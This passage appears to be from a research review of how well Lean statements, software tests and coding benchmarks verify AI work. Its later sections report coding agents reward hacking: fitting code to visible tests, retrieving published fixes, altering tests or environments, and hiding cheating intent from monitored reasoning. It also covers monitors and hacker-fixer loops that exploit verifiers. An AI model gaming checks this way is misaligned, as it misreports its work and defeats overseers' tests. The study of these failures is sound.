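| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
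| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The audit covered seven versions of miniF2F, so its 398 certified findings can include the same bad statement up to seven times. A single statement can also trigger several checks, and half of the findings (199) come from the use of axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Dividing 398 by the 10,318 problems therefore does not show that 3.9% of benchmark problems are defective.

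Most of the other findings are only warnings, because the condition that makes a formula safe may be somewhere the program didn't detect it. The programs miss any well-formed statement that expresses the wrong problem, and they can't detect errors in the original problem. One ProverBench problem gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The pair x = 0, y = 1 solves the equation, but the formula's left side is then √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The formula has x and u swapped, an error that no translation into Lean could fix.

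Correcting faulty statements raised provers' scores in some cases and lowered them in others. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems whose certified defects had made them unprovable. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, up from zero for both. In ProofNet, many of the faulty statements were too weak, and provers scored lower on a human-corrected version. The two effects can partly cancel within one benchmark, so a plausible overall score is little evidence that the problems are sound.

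### OpenAI's 722 papers

The same gap affects new mathematics, including the 722 papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. An internal model produced the papers. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised more, but gave no figure.

Other counts differ. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported two days after the release that Lean had verified 162 of the papers, or 22%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) counted problems instead and found that 42% of the 372, or about 156, had a complete Lean certificate. In November, Buzzard wrote that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but he also mentioned 290 theorems with code. Since 45% of the 722 papers is about 325, the two figures can't both be exact counts of papers. Some of the variation probably comes from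 OpenAI's later additions, and some from the difference between having Lean code and having a Lean proof of the main result.

According to the Xena Project post, about 38 of the 290 papers have Lean code that does not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary impressive.

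A later release has a similar mismatch. In December, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The proof does not cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

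OpenAI withdrew three of the October papers within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable, because all three withdrawals came from one error. If 45% of the papers had code and the code made no difference, a single error would still fall among the others 55% of the time. A better reason to trust the formalized results is that Lean checks their proofs, provided that the statements are right. In a note quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

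Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, according to Leech and colleagues. As of November, Buzzard knew of no systematic check, though he had no reason to expect that the statements would fail one. In the Proofs and Prompts essay *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects to people treating the problems as solved on the day of the release. He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this belief as trust in an authority. He wants mathematicians to study the arguments until they are convinced themselves.

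How hard a formal statement is to check depends on the definitions it uses. One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that its Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which people have already reviewed. An expert can read the statement in a few minutes.

### The classification of finite simple groups

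A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the classification theorem, each either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the original proof as roughly 15,000 pages long and written by about 100 mathematicians.

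Axiom's agents wrote a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 43.1 million lines long, in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work also exposed a problem in a published argument, which their proof avoids by another route. Lean has therefore checked this proof more thoroughly than any person could.

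The statement has had far less scrutiny. The theorem is only a few lines long, but it depends on definitions of all the groups on the list, and Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic ones. The definitions are in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. Buzzard reports that the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. He has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

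This evidence helps detect some mistakes but not others. Suppose the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, accidentally described some other group. The Monster would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof could exist. But if the definition of one of the infinite families were too loose and let in groups that don't belong there, the theorem would still be true, and even easier to prove, since it would rule out less. In the extreme case, a list with an entry for "any other simple group" would make the theorem trivial.

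To catch a definition that is too loose, someone has to prove more about the groups on the list. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, built 15 of the sporadic groups and eight of the infinite families, and proved that the groups are simple and how many elements each has. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, and a mistaken definition would be unlikely to produce a simple group of exactly that size. Höhn's definitions are separate from Axiom's, so they would support Axiom's theorem only if someone proved that both sets describe the same groups.

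### Ways to check a statement

Expert reading is the most trusted method, and good tools can reduce how much there is to read. The checking tool comparator takes the theorem from one file and the proof from another, according to its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages. The prover then can't quietly change the theorem, and a reader can concentrate on the first file and the definitions it uses. For ten earlier results that OpenAI released in August, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calculates that a reader needs to check 12 Lean statements instead of 249 pages. But the files describe the statements as "agent-reviewed", so a person still has reason to read them.

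Even reading a formal statement can be slow when its definitions are new. Buzzard cites the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose formal statement needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Lean's public leaderboard avoids this by preferring problems that people can state with Mathlib's existing definitions and perhaps a page of extra ones. This makes the statements easier to trust but leaves out much of modern mathematics.

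Another method is to prove consequences that the right statement or definition should have, as Höhn did. A reviewer can start with small cases. Putting a = b = c = 0 into Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem exposes the fault in a few seconds. The reviewer can also try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone, or look for an example that satisfies all of them, which would rule out the kind of contradiction found in CombiBench.

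In back-translation, a model translates the Lean statement into ordinary language without seeing the original problem, and a person or another model compares the translation with the original. This can reveal a missing condition without requiring the person to read Lean. However, the model may recognize a famous theorem and write its usual statement instead of translating the Lean. For example, if a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem left out the condition that the numbers be positive, the model might add it to the translation, hiding the error.

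A model can also compare the problem directly with its Lean statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems with known faults or corrections, asking about six types of error for each, for a total of 552 judgements. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, caught 91% of the real errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, and its overall accuracy was 54.6%. These figures imply that it raised a false alarm in about half of the judgements where there was no error.

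Such a reviewer can still save some work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 judgements concern real errors. At these rates the model would flag about 560 judgements, including 91 of the real errors, so a person who checked only those would miss nine. The model would be a poor source of reward, because a policy that writes its own formal statements could learn to produce the kinds of error the model misses. It was much better at detecting missing content and wrong definitions than translations that changed the meaning. Newer models may do better, but the test did not measure performance on statements that someone has deliberately made misleading.

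### Specifications for software

Programs raise the same problem, as the loose specification for a median function showed. The developer has to write the specification, often without a textbook theorem to compare it with. A proof covers every permitted input, but only the properties included in the specification.

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times, rules this out. A list of whole numbers then has only one correct output. The specification still doesn't limit running time, so a proof that the program meets it would be valid even if the program took a year to finish.

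*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives an example of training a model on weak specifications. The tasks were in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. In Dafny, a "requires" line gives the conditions on a function's inputs, an "ensures" line gives what must be true of its output, and an automatic verifier tries to prove that the code meets this specification. Tan used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems converted to this form. The model's average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

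Much of this improvement may have been illusory. Tan found that the answers to five of the held-out tasks became short and repetitive during training. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the specification required only that the answer be at least zero. The policy returned 0 every time, and the verifier correctly accepted it.

In another task, the program had to calculate how much of a farm was left after two roads had been built across it. The specification defined a helper function with the complete formula, ab − a − b + 1, and required the program to return the same value. The policy wrote a program that only called the helper. Whether this is a false acceptance depends on the goal. The program gives the right answer, which is enough for a user who only wants the area. But the example is nearly worthless for training, because the policy has learned to copy a formula from the question instead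 of working one out.

Five tasks are too few to show how much of the gain came from such shortcuts. Tan then used Vericoding, a verified-programming benchmark that includes 2,334 Dafny tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the plain-language description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Of these tasks, 1,149 passed the filter. The filter also removed tasks that were too easy, so the rejected tasks did not necessarily have faulty specifications.

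On the filtered tasks, training raised the held-out reward from 0.003 to 0.247, but the reward fell to 0.097 by the end. The lower scores are partly due to harder tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing weak specifications. A 30-billion-parameter model did better when it could see the verifier's error messages and had up to four attempts at each task. Its success rate rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% after. The thesis's abstract gives the improvement as 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% is the smaller model's final reward with one attempt. The larger model's setup also penalized it for changing the specification or using a command that tells Dafny to assume a contradiction.

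Better specifications narrow the gap, but they always leave something out. For a compression library, a natural theorem is that compressing any file and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged satisfies this theorem while saving no space. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens when someone opens a damaged or malicious file that no compressor would have produced. In one compression library verified in Lean, both reported bugs lay outside what had been proved.

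A proof can also be about a model of the program instead of the code that people run. Tan gives the example of Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services for deciding who may access what. The production version is written in Rust, while the specification is in Lean. Amazon's engineers connect the two by running extensive tests on both, so the assurance users get from the Lean proofs also depends on the quality of those tests.

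## What software tests accept and reject

Most software has no formal specification, so developers rely on test suites, which can err in both directions.

Suppose the tests for a median function use only lists of odd length, such as 5, 1, 3. A function that sorts the list and returns the upper middle value passes them all, because an odd-length list has only one middle value. But for 1, 3, 5, 7 it returns 5 instead of 4. Suppose another test gives the function an empty list and requires an error with the exact message "median of empty list". A function that raises the right kind of error with the message "no data" fails, even though the task didn't specify the wording. Adding tests can fix the first problem, but each new test may also check for something the task didn't require.

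### How a past bug fix becomes a reward

Larger coding tasks often come from the history of open-source projects. A contributor who fixes a bug submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the project's code. It often contains new tests as well as the repair. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes a pipeline that turns pull requests into training tasks:

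1. It splits the request into a fix patch (the repaired code) and a test patch (the new tests).
2. It restores the project to its state before the fix, inside an isolated environment, and writes a script that runs the tests.
3. It runs the script with only the test patch in place, which must fail, and then with both patches, which must pass. If either result is wrong, an AI agent repairs the script.

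In training, the policy receives a description of the problem and the old code. Its reward depends only on whether the script passes or fails.

SWE-bench Verified has the same design. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the benchmark also runs regression tests, which pass both before and after the human fix and should catch damage to other features. The model sees neither kind of test, and an attempt fails if any test fails.

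The before-and-after check shows only that the tests distinguish the old code from one particular fix. A model will usually write a different fix, and the check doesn't show which other fixes the tests accept or reject.

### Wrong patches that pass

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how many wrong patches pass software tests. They strengthened the tests for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, then reran patches from the 30 agents that led the benchmark's public ranking at the end of 2025.

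The first stage targets code that the tests never run. GPT-5 wrote new tests after seeing the problem, the human fix and the original tests, and it loosened any test that depended on details of that fix. A program then traced which nearby lines the fix could affect, and GPT-5 wrote more tests for the lines that no test had run.

The second stage targets code that the tests run without properly checking the result. GPT-5 wrote variants of the human fix that still passed the original tests but contained subtle mistakes. Some of these apparent mistakes are harmless, so a majority vote of three model judgements decided whether each variant behaved differently from the human fix. GPT-5 added a test for each wrong variant that passed, and loosened any test that a correct variant failed.

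In the first stage, the first draft of the new tests exposed at least one bad patch on 190 tasks, and reaching more lines of code raised this only to 198. The deliberately wrong variants in the second stage raised it to 251, half of the benchmark.

Stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, moving it to fifth place. Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches and found faulty logic in 47. Another 35 handled the main case but missed other cases.

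In one task, from the web framework Django, the software passes a database password to another program. The human fix converts the password to text first, because the receiving function accepts only text. Twenty-five patches skipped the conversion and still passed, since the original test tried only the password "secret". The new test uses passwords that aren't text, such as numbers, and catches a real crash. But the problem description, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention such passwords, so a critic could fairly call handling them an unstated requirement.

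To address that worry, the team inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand. For 53 tasks, the tests checked for something specific to the human fix, and the team corrected them before calculating the results above. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, about 15% of the original passes. The exact figure therefore depends a good deal on human judgement about a small number of tasks, but even the lower figure is large.

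### Right patches that fail

OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found mostly the opposite fault. OpenAI had tried to remove bad tasks in 2024, when three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems and it kept 500. The new audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

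They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. A task from the code-checking tool pylint asks for type hints in its diagrams, but the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A working solution with any other function name fails at the import.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems at once. The task describes only one of them, while the tests check all three.
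- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, and the other 362 in the benchmark went unexamined. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. OpenAI chose the 138 because a model often failed them. Overly strict tests are one cause of such failures, so this selection made strict tests easier to find. It also hid tests that are too loose, since those tend to produce passes. This explains how the two audits could find opposite faults in the same benchmark.

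A test that checks for details missing from the task description may reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't require, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from Django's release notes.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers several programming languages. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. The flagged tasks went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed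 each task and formed a view before seeing the automated analysis.

The agent review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers 249 (34.1%). The engineers' labels for what was wrong overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often found several faults in one task. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

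Nobody rechecked the tasks that the filter missed, so the true share could be higher. Loose tests are the flaw it is most likely to have missed, because a reader has to imagine a mistake that the test would fail to catch. Yu and colleagues' method instead produces an actual wrong patch that passes. When they applied it to 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, agents' scores fell by 16.46 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. They chose only tasks that at least one agent had passed, which makes loose tests easier to find.

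The LessWrong post *swe bench pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set that classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, because a task with loose tests is broken but easy to pass. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every public ranking publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

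### What maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers may reject a patch even if it passes fair and thorough tests, because they also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and won't cause problems later.

Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches as they would review real contributions. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without knowing which patches were written by AI and which by humans.

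The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection partly reflects taste or chance. The researchers therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this correction, merge rates were about 24 percentage points below test scores on average, compared with about 35 points before it, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

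Some of this gap concerns readability or style, but the maintainers also rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Better tests could have caught those failures.

The result calls for caution because the agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. For this reason, the researchers don't claim that the models couldn't write mergeable code. The maintainers reviewed the patches without the automatic checks that projects normally run, and they may have recognized some of the old human patches. They were also told to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. There were only 47 human patches, so the 68% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%.

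The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests. These covered 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. This is fewer than OpenAI's audit would suggest, but 27 problems are too few for a firm conclusion.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, applies a similar standard to newer models. Open-source maintainers wrote the grading criteria, and a patch that misses any essential criterion scores zero. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score in Cognition's results, 45.5%. It scored 54.6% on the previous, easier version. These scores are weighted averages over criteria, so they don't measure the share of patches that a maintainer would merge.

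### What faulty tests do in training

Loose tests accept the same wrong program every time, whereas researchers usually simulate random errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this difference matters, using MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and an extended version with about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the original tests and another on the extra ones. Both copies trained on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, and Zhang repeated the comparison five times.

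The loose tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the stricter suite. On 292 new tasks, where both models were scored with extra tests, the model trained on the stricter suite finished 0.20 points ahead. The extra reward therefore reflected no extra skill. The loose tests did little measurable harm, but they could have reduced the gain from training by as much as a third, because the 95% upper limit on the gap is 0.75 points and training improved the models by only about 2 points in total.

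The policy did not learn to exploit the gaps in the tests, partly because right and wrong programs that pass in the same group earn the same advantage, so nothing favours the wrong ones. But in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all of the positive advantage went to wrong programs. Even so, their share of the rewards did not grow during training. Zhang found that the untrained model already made the same mistakes, and that the wrong programs on the most affected task were all different. In the decimal-sum experiments of Egashira and colleagues, a single word earned a reward on every question, whereas here each task has its own gap, so there is probably no general habit for the policy to learn. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might learn one. Models that deliberately defeat their tests are a separate problem.

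The stricter tests were also imperfect. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded attempts that had failed the extra tests and could confirm that the program was wrong in only 47.57% of them. Many of the other failures came from faults in the extra tests, such as inputs that the task didn't allow.

Most of the false passes came from a minority of tasks, and identifying these before training takes little compute. Zhang drew 16 answers per task from the untrained model and checked which answers passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the tasks this check flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts during training were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the others. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of all false passes.

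Overly strict tests cause a different problem, because they can train the policy to guess the names that the original developers chose. If every attempt fails, the only loss is computing time. But if one attempt in eight happens to choose the function name that a hidden test imports, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven, which may be equally good, −0.38 each.

The Qwen Team tried to remove such tasks before training. It built a judge, an AI agent that can read the code and run commands, to decide whether a task's instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Deciding whether the tests match was harder. When the judge also saw the human fix, about 76% of the tasks it approved for matching tests had them, according to human labels, and it approved 87% of all the tasks that had matching tests.

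Training on the filtered tasks gave better results on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the comparison used one internal model and SWE-Bench Pro has the faults that OpenAI described.

*The Verification Horizon* reports that the filter also found faults much more often in problems that a model never solved than in those the model solved often. A developer who picks the hardest training tasks to challenge a strong model will therefore collect a disproportionate number of faulty ones.

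### Tests written by models

Good tests are scarce, and a coding agent usually has no access to the tests used to evaluate its code, so models increasingly write their own. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models write these tests. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks and ran each model's tests for a task on all of that task's patches. About a third of the patches had passed the official tests.

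The table shows four of the agents. J is the measure of verifier quality used earlier, and a run that gives no usable verdict counts as a mistake. To count in the last column, the tests must fail on the old code, pass on the human fix and classify every other patch correctly.

| Model writing the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | J | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
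| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.57% | 50.20% | 0.39 | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.74% | 62.19% | 0.46 | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% | 0.53 | 7.11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% | 0.51 | 5.49% |

Human-written tests for past fixes often accept wrong patches, while three of these four models err more often by rejecting correct patches than by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar finding that 61.9% of model-written tests for repairs were defective and rejected even the human fix.

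Some of these errors are disputable. One task, from the web server Caddy, concerns a setting that lists several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's tests did not, so they accepted a patch that counts as wrong. They also required an error when the setting is empty, so they rejected a patch that counts as correct. The problem description covers neither case, so both test suites rely on assumptions.

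*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out a further weakness when one agent writes both the patch and the tests. If the agent misses the fact that a list can be empty, it will probably leave that case out of both the code and the tests, and the tests will pass. The paper's system gives the two jobs to separate agents. One writes a test from the problem description without seeing any patch, and the other revises its patch until the test passes but can't change the test. Both agents can still misread the description in the same way.

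Whether tests help a coding agent depends on their quality. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified without tests. With tests written by another copy of the same model, it solved only 57.3%, because it changed its patches to satisfy bad tests. With tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 65.3%.

Tao and colleagues then trained the test writer by reinforcement learning. A test received no reward unless it failed on the old code and passed on the human fix. The size of the reward depended on how well the test separated correct from incorrect patches among up to eight others, as labelled by the official tests, and only a perfect separation received the full reward. Using several patches addresses the weakness of the simple before-and-after check, which uses only one fix. With both agents trained, the system solved 72.6%. Most of the improvement came from training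 the repair agent, which reached 68.3% without tests, and the full system also used more computation.

Another approach is to train a model to predict the verdict without running the code. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. Its accuracy was 88.0% when the wrong programs failed at least half of their tests, but 66.8% when they passed 70% to 90% of them.

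## Models that pass the tests without doing the task

In Zhang's experiment, wrong programs passed loose tests by accident, and the policy never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. But coding agents sometimes try to pass the tests without doing the task. They write code that recognizes the visible test inputs and returns the expected outputs, look up the original developers' published fix, or alter the files and programs that do the grading.

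A model that looks up a bug's published fix usually produces a correct patch, and a user who only wants the bug gone may not mind. When the tests supply the training reward, though, this pass is a false acceptance. The model learns to search for published fixes, which most new bugs don't have.

ImpossibleBench is a benchmark that makes deliberate cheating easier to identify. In each problem, one visible test expects a wrong value, so a correct program fails. An agent that passes has almost certainly tailored its code to that test or tampered with the test itself. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites cheating rates of up to 76% for frontier models on ImpossibleBench's realistic variants.

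Agents also cheat on tasks they could solve honestly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known fix. Asking for honesty may not help. In a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR, the cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt asked the model not to cheat, and 95% when it asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models cheat more often.

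### Why tests are more exposed than a kernel

Lean's kernel can check a finished proof in a separate process, but a test suite has to run the agent's own code, often on a machine the agent has been using. The agent needs much of its access to that machine because fixing a project requires reading files, changing them and running programs. The test result then depends on things the agent may be able to change, such as the test settings, the installed software or the clock that times the code.

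In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them. The models found a way to cheat on 323 of the tasks (16%), even though they could not see the verifiers' source code. For example, one task was to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes, and some agents instead faked the program that reports the sizes. Because the models were told to cheat, the 16% doesn't show how often they would do so unprompted.

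### The Verification Horizon

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* judges verifiers on scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A verifier is scalable if it is practical to run at the scale training requires, faithful to the extent that it reflects the user's intention, and robust if its verdicts stay reliable on unusual or adversarial attempts, including those of a policy that keeps improving. The team thinks most verifiers have only two of these properties. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of the intention, AI judges are scalable and faithful but exploitable, and expert review is faithful and robust but too expensive to use at scale.

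The team's own data show that tests have limited robustness. The team reviewed bug-fixing attempts by one of its models, Qwen-Turbo. The team had already removed later changes from each project's history and cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it. The model passed 59.99% of the time overall.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
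| Searches the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Chooses a patch by reasoning about the grader | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Alters the test settings or environment | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Searches outside sources for information about the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieves the fix itself | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Alters tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% |

Only the two behaviours that involve actively looking for the published fix were associated with above-average success. The team infers that its precautions had made the other behaviours less effective. Alternatively, agents may tamper mainly when they are stuck, in which case the low pass rates partly reflect harder tasks. The categories are also broad. Altering the tests, for example, includes a case where an agent added a file to reproduce a bug but left the existing tests unchanged.

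The team then trained the model with and without a monitor. The monitor checks the record of each attempt, including commands, network use and files opened, and lowers the reward when it finds a listed pattern, such as opening the original pull request. Periodically, an AI reviewer searches recent attempts for new shortcuts to add to the list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

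| Result after training | Tests alone | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor had a pass rate 7.7 points higher, so a developer who looked only at the test results would have chosen it. However, more than half of its passes on SWE-bench Verified triggered the monitor.

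The same monitor applies the penalties and produces the scores, so any shortcut it misses counts as a clean pass. The true rate of hacked solutions could therefore be higher than 0.56%. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which penalties taught models to hide their intention to cheat from their written reasoning while they kept cheating. Recorded actions are harder to hide, but a model could still switch to shortcuts that are not on the list. The 20-point rise in clean passes may not reflect new skill, because the first row counts an attempt as a failure even if the model copied a fix it could have written itself.

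### Whether verifiers must keep changing

The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers. The run without a monitor supports this for one verifier, since the tests stayed the same and the rate of clean passes fell sharply late in training. But the team reports no run that kept the monitor's list of patterns fixed, so the experiment can't show whether the first version would have been enough.

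The paper's other experiments don't settle the question. For web pages, training with a judge that saw only code and screenshots led the policy to write longer and longer code, while training with a judge that operated the page in a browser did not. This shows only that one verifier was better than another. For programs built from scratch, the team revised an AI evaluator's instructions three times, and the share of cases in which it picked the best of up to four programs rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fourth revision with more detailed rules lowered the figure to 59.6%, so rebuilding a verifier can also make it worse. In the remaining experiment, training on engineers' reactions in old conversations raised the score on a private benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. No policy was learning to win over those engineers during training, so the result provides little evidence about robustness.

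The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it behaves as intended. The theorem supports their argument less than it seems to, because a verifier can reject whatever it can't confirm, as a proof checker does, and because the theorem doesn't depend on how capable the policy is.

Zhong and colleagues come closer to a direct test, because they hardened verifiers using a weaker model and then attacked them with stronger ones. A "hacker" agent tries to pass without solving the task, and a "fixer" changes the verifier to block whatever worked. A "solver" then attempts the task honestly, to check that the new verifier still accepts real solutions. This cycle repeats up to ten times, with Gemini 3 Flash as both the hacker and the fixer. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after hardening.

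| Attacker | KernelBench | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told of known exploits | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no hints | 61% → 0% | – |

In KernelBench, models write fast programs for graphics chips, called kernels (unrelated to proof kernels). The 100 tasks that the researchers hardened share one checker, so a repair found on one task protects the rest, and the repaired checker held up against stronger attackers. Terminal Bench has many kinds of task, each with its own checks, and the known exploits still worked on its tasks 39% of the time.

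While hardening KernelBench, the fixer also blocked a legitimate way of compiling code. The check missed this because the researchers, to save computing time, had replaced the solver with a stored reference solution that didn't use that method.

Regular auditing is therefore good advice for varied tasks with complicated environments. The claim that every fixed verifier eventually fails goes beyond the evidence.

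### How the habit starts

A model can learn to cheat before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues studied this with a number puzzle in which the model received a solution file and a test file and could edit both. The reward depended on the tests, but the researchers separately checked whether the arithmetic was right.

When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly, two of eight models learned to cheat. In another experiment, they added an earlier stage that trained models to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the tests, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, contained cheating. After this stage, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and eventually cheated more than 96% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed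 near zero. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B cheated in fewer than 20% of attempts, but in about 80% in a later experiment where at least 5% of the examples contained cheating.

The habit also carried over to HumanEval. Among Qwen2.5-7B's programs that passed the visible tests, the share that an AI monitor judged to be cheating rose from 3% to 38%. In the puzzle, this model had altered the test file, but on HumanEval the models wrote the visible answers into their code. They had apparently learned a general tendency to cheat rather than a single method.

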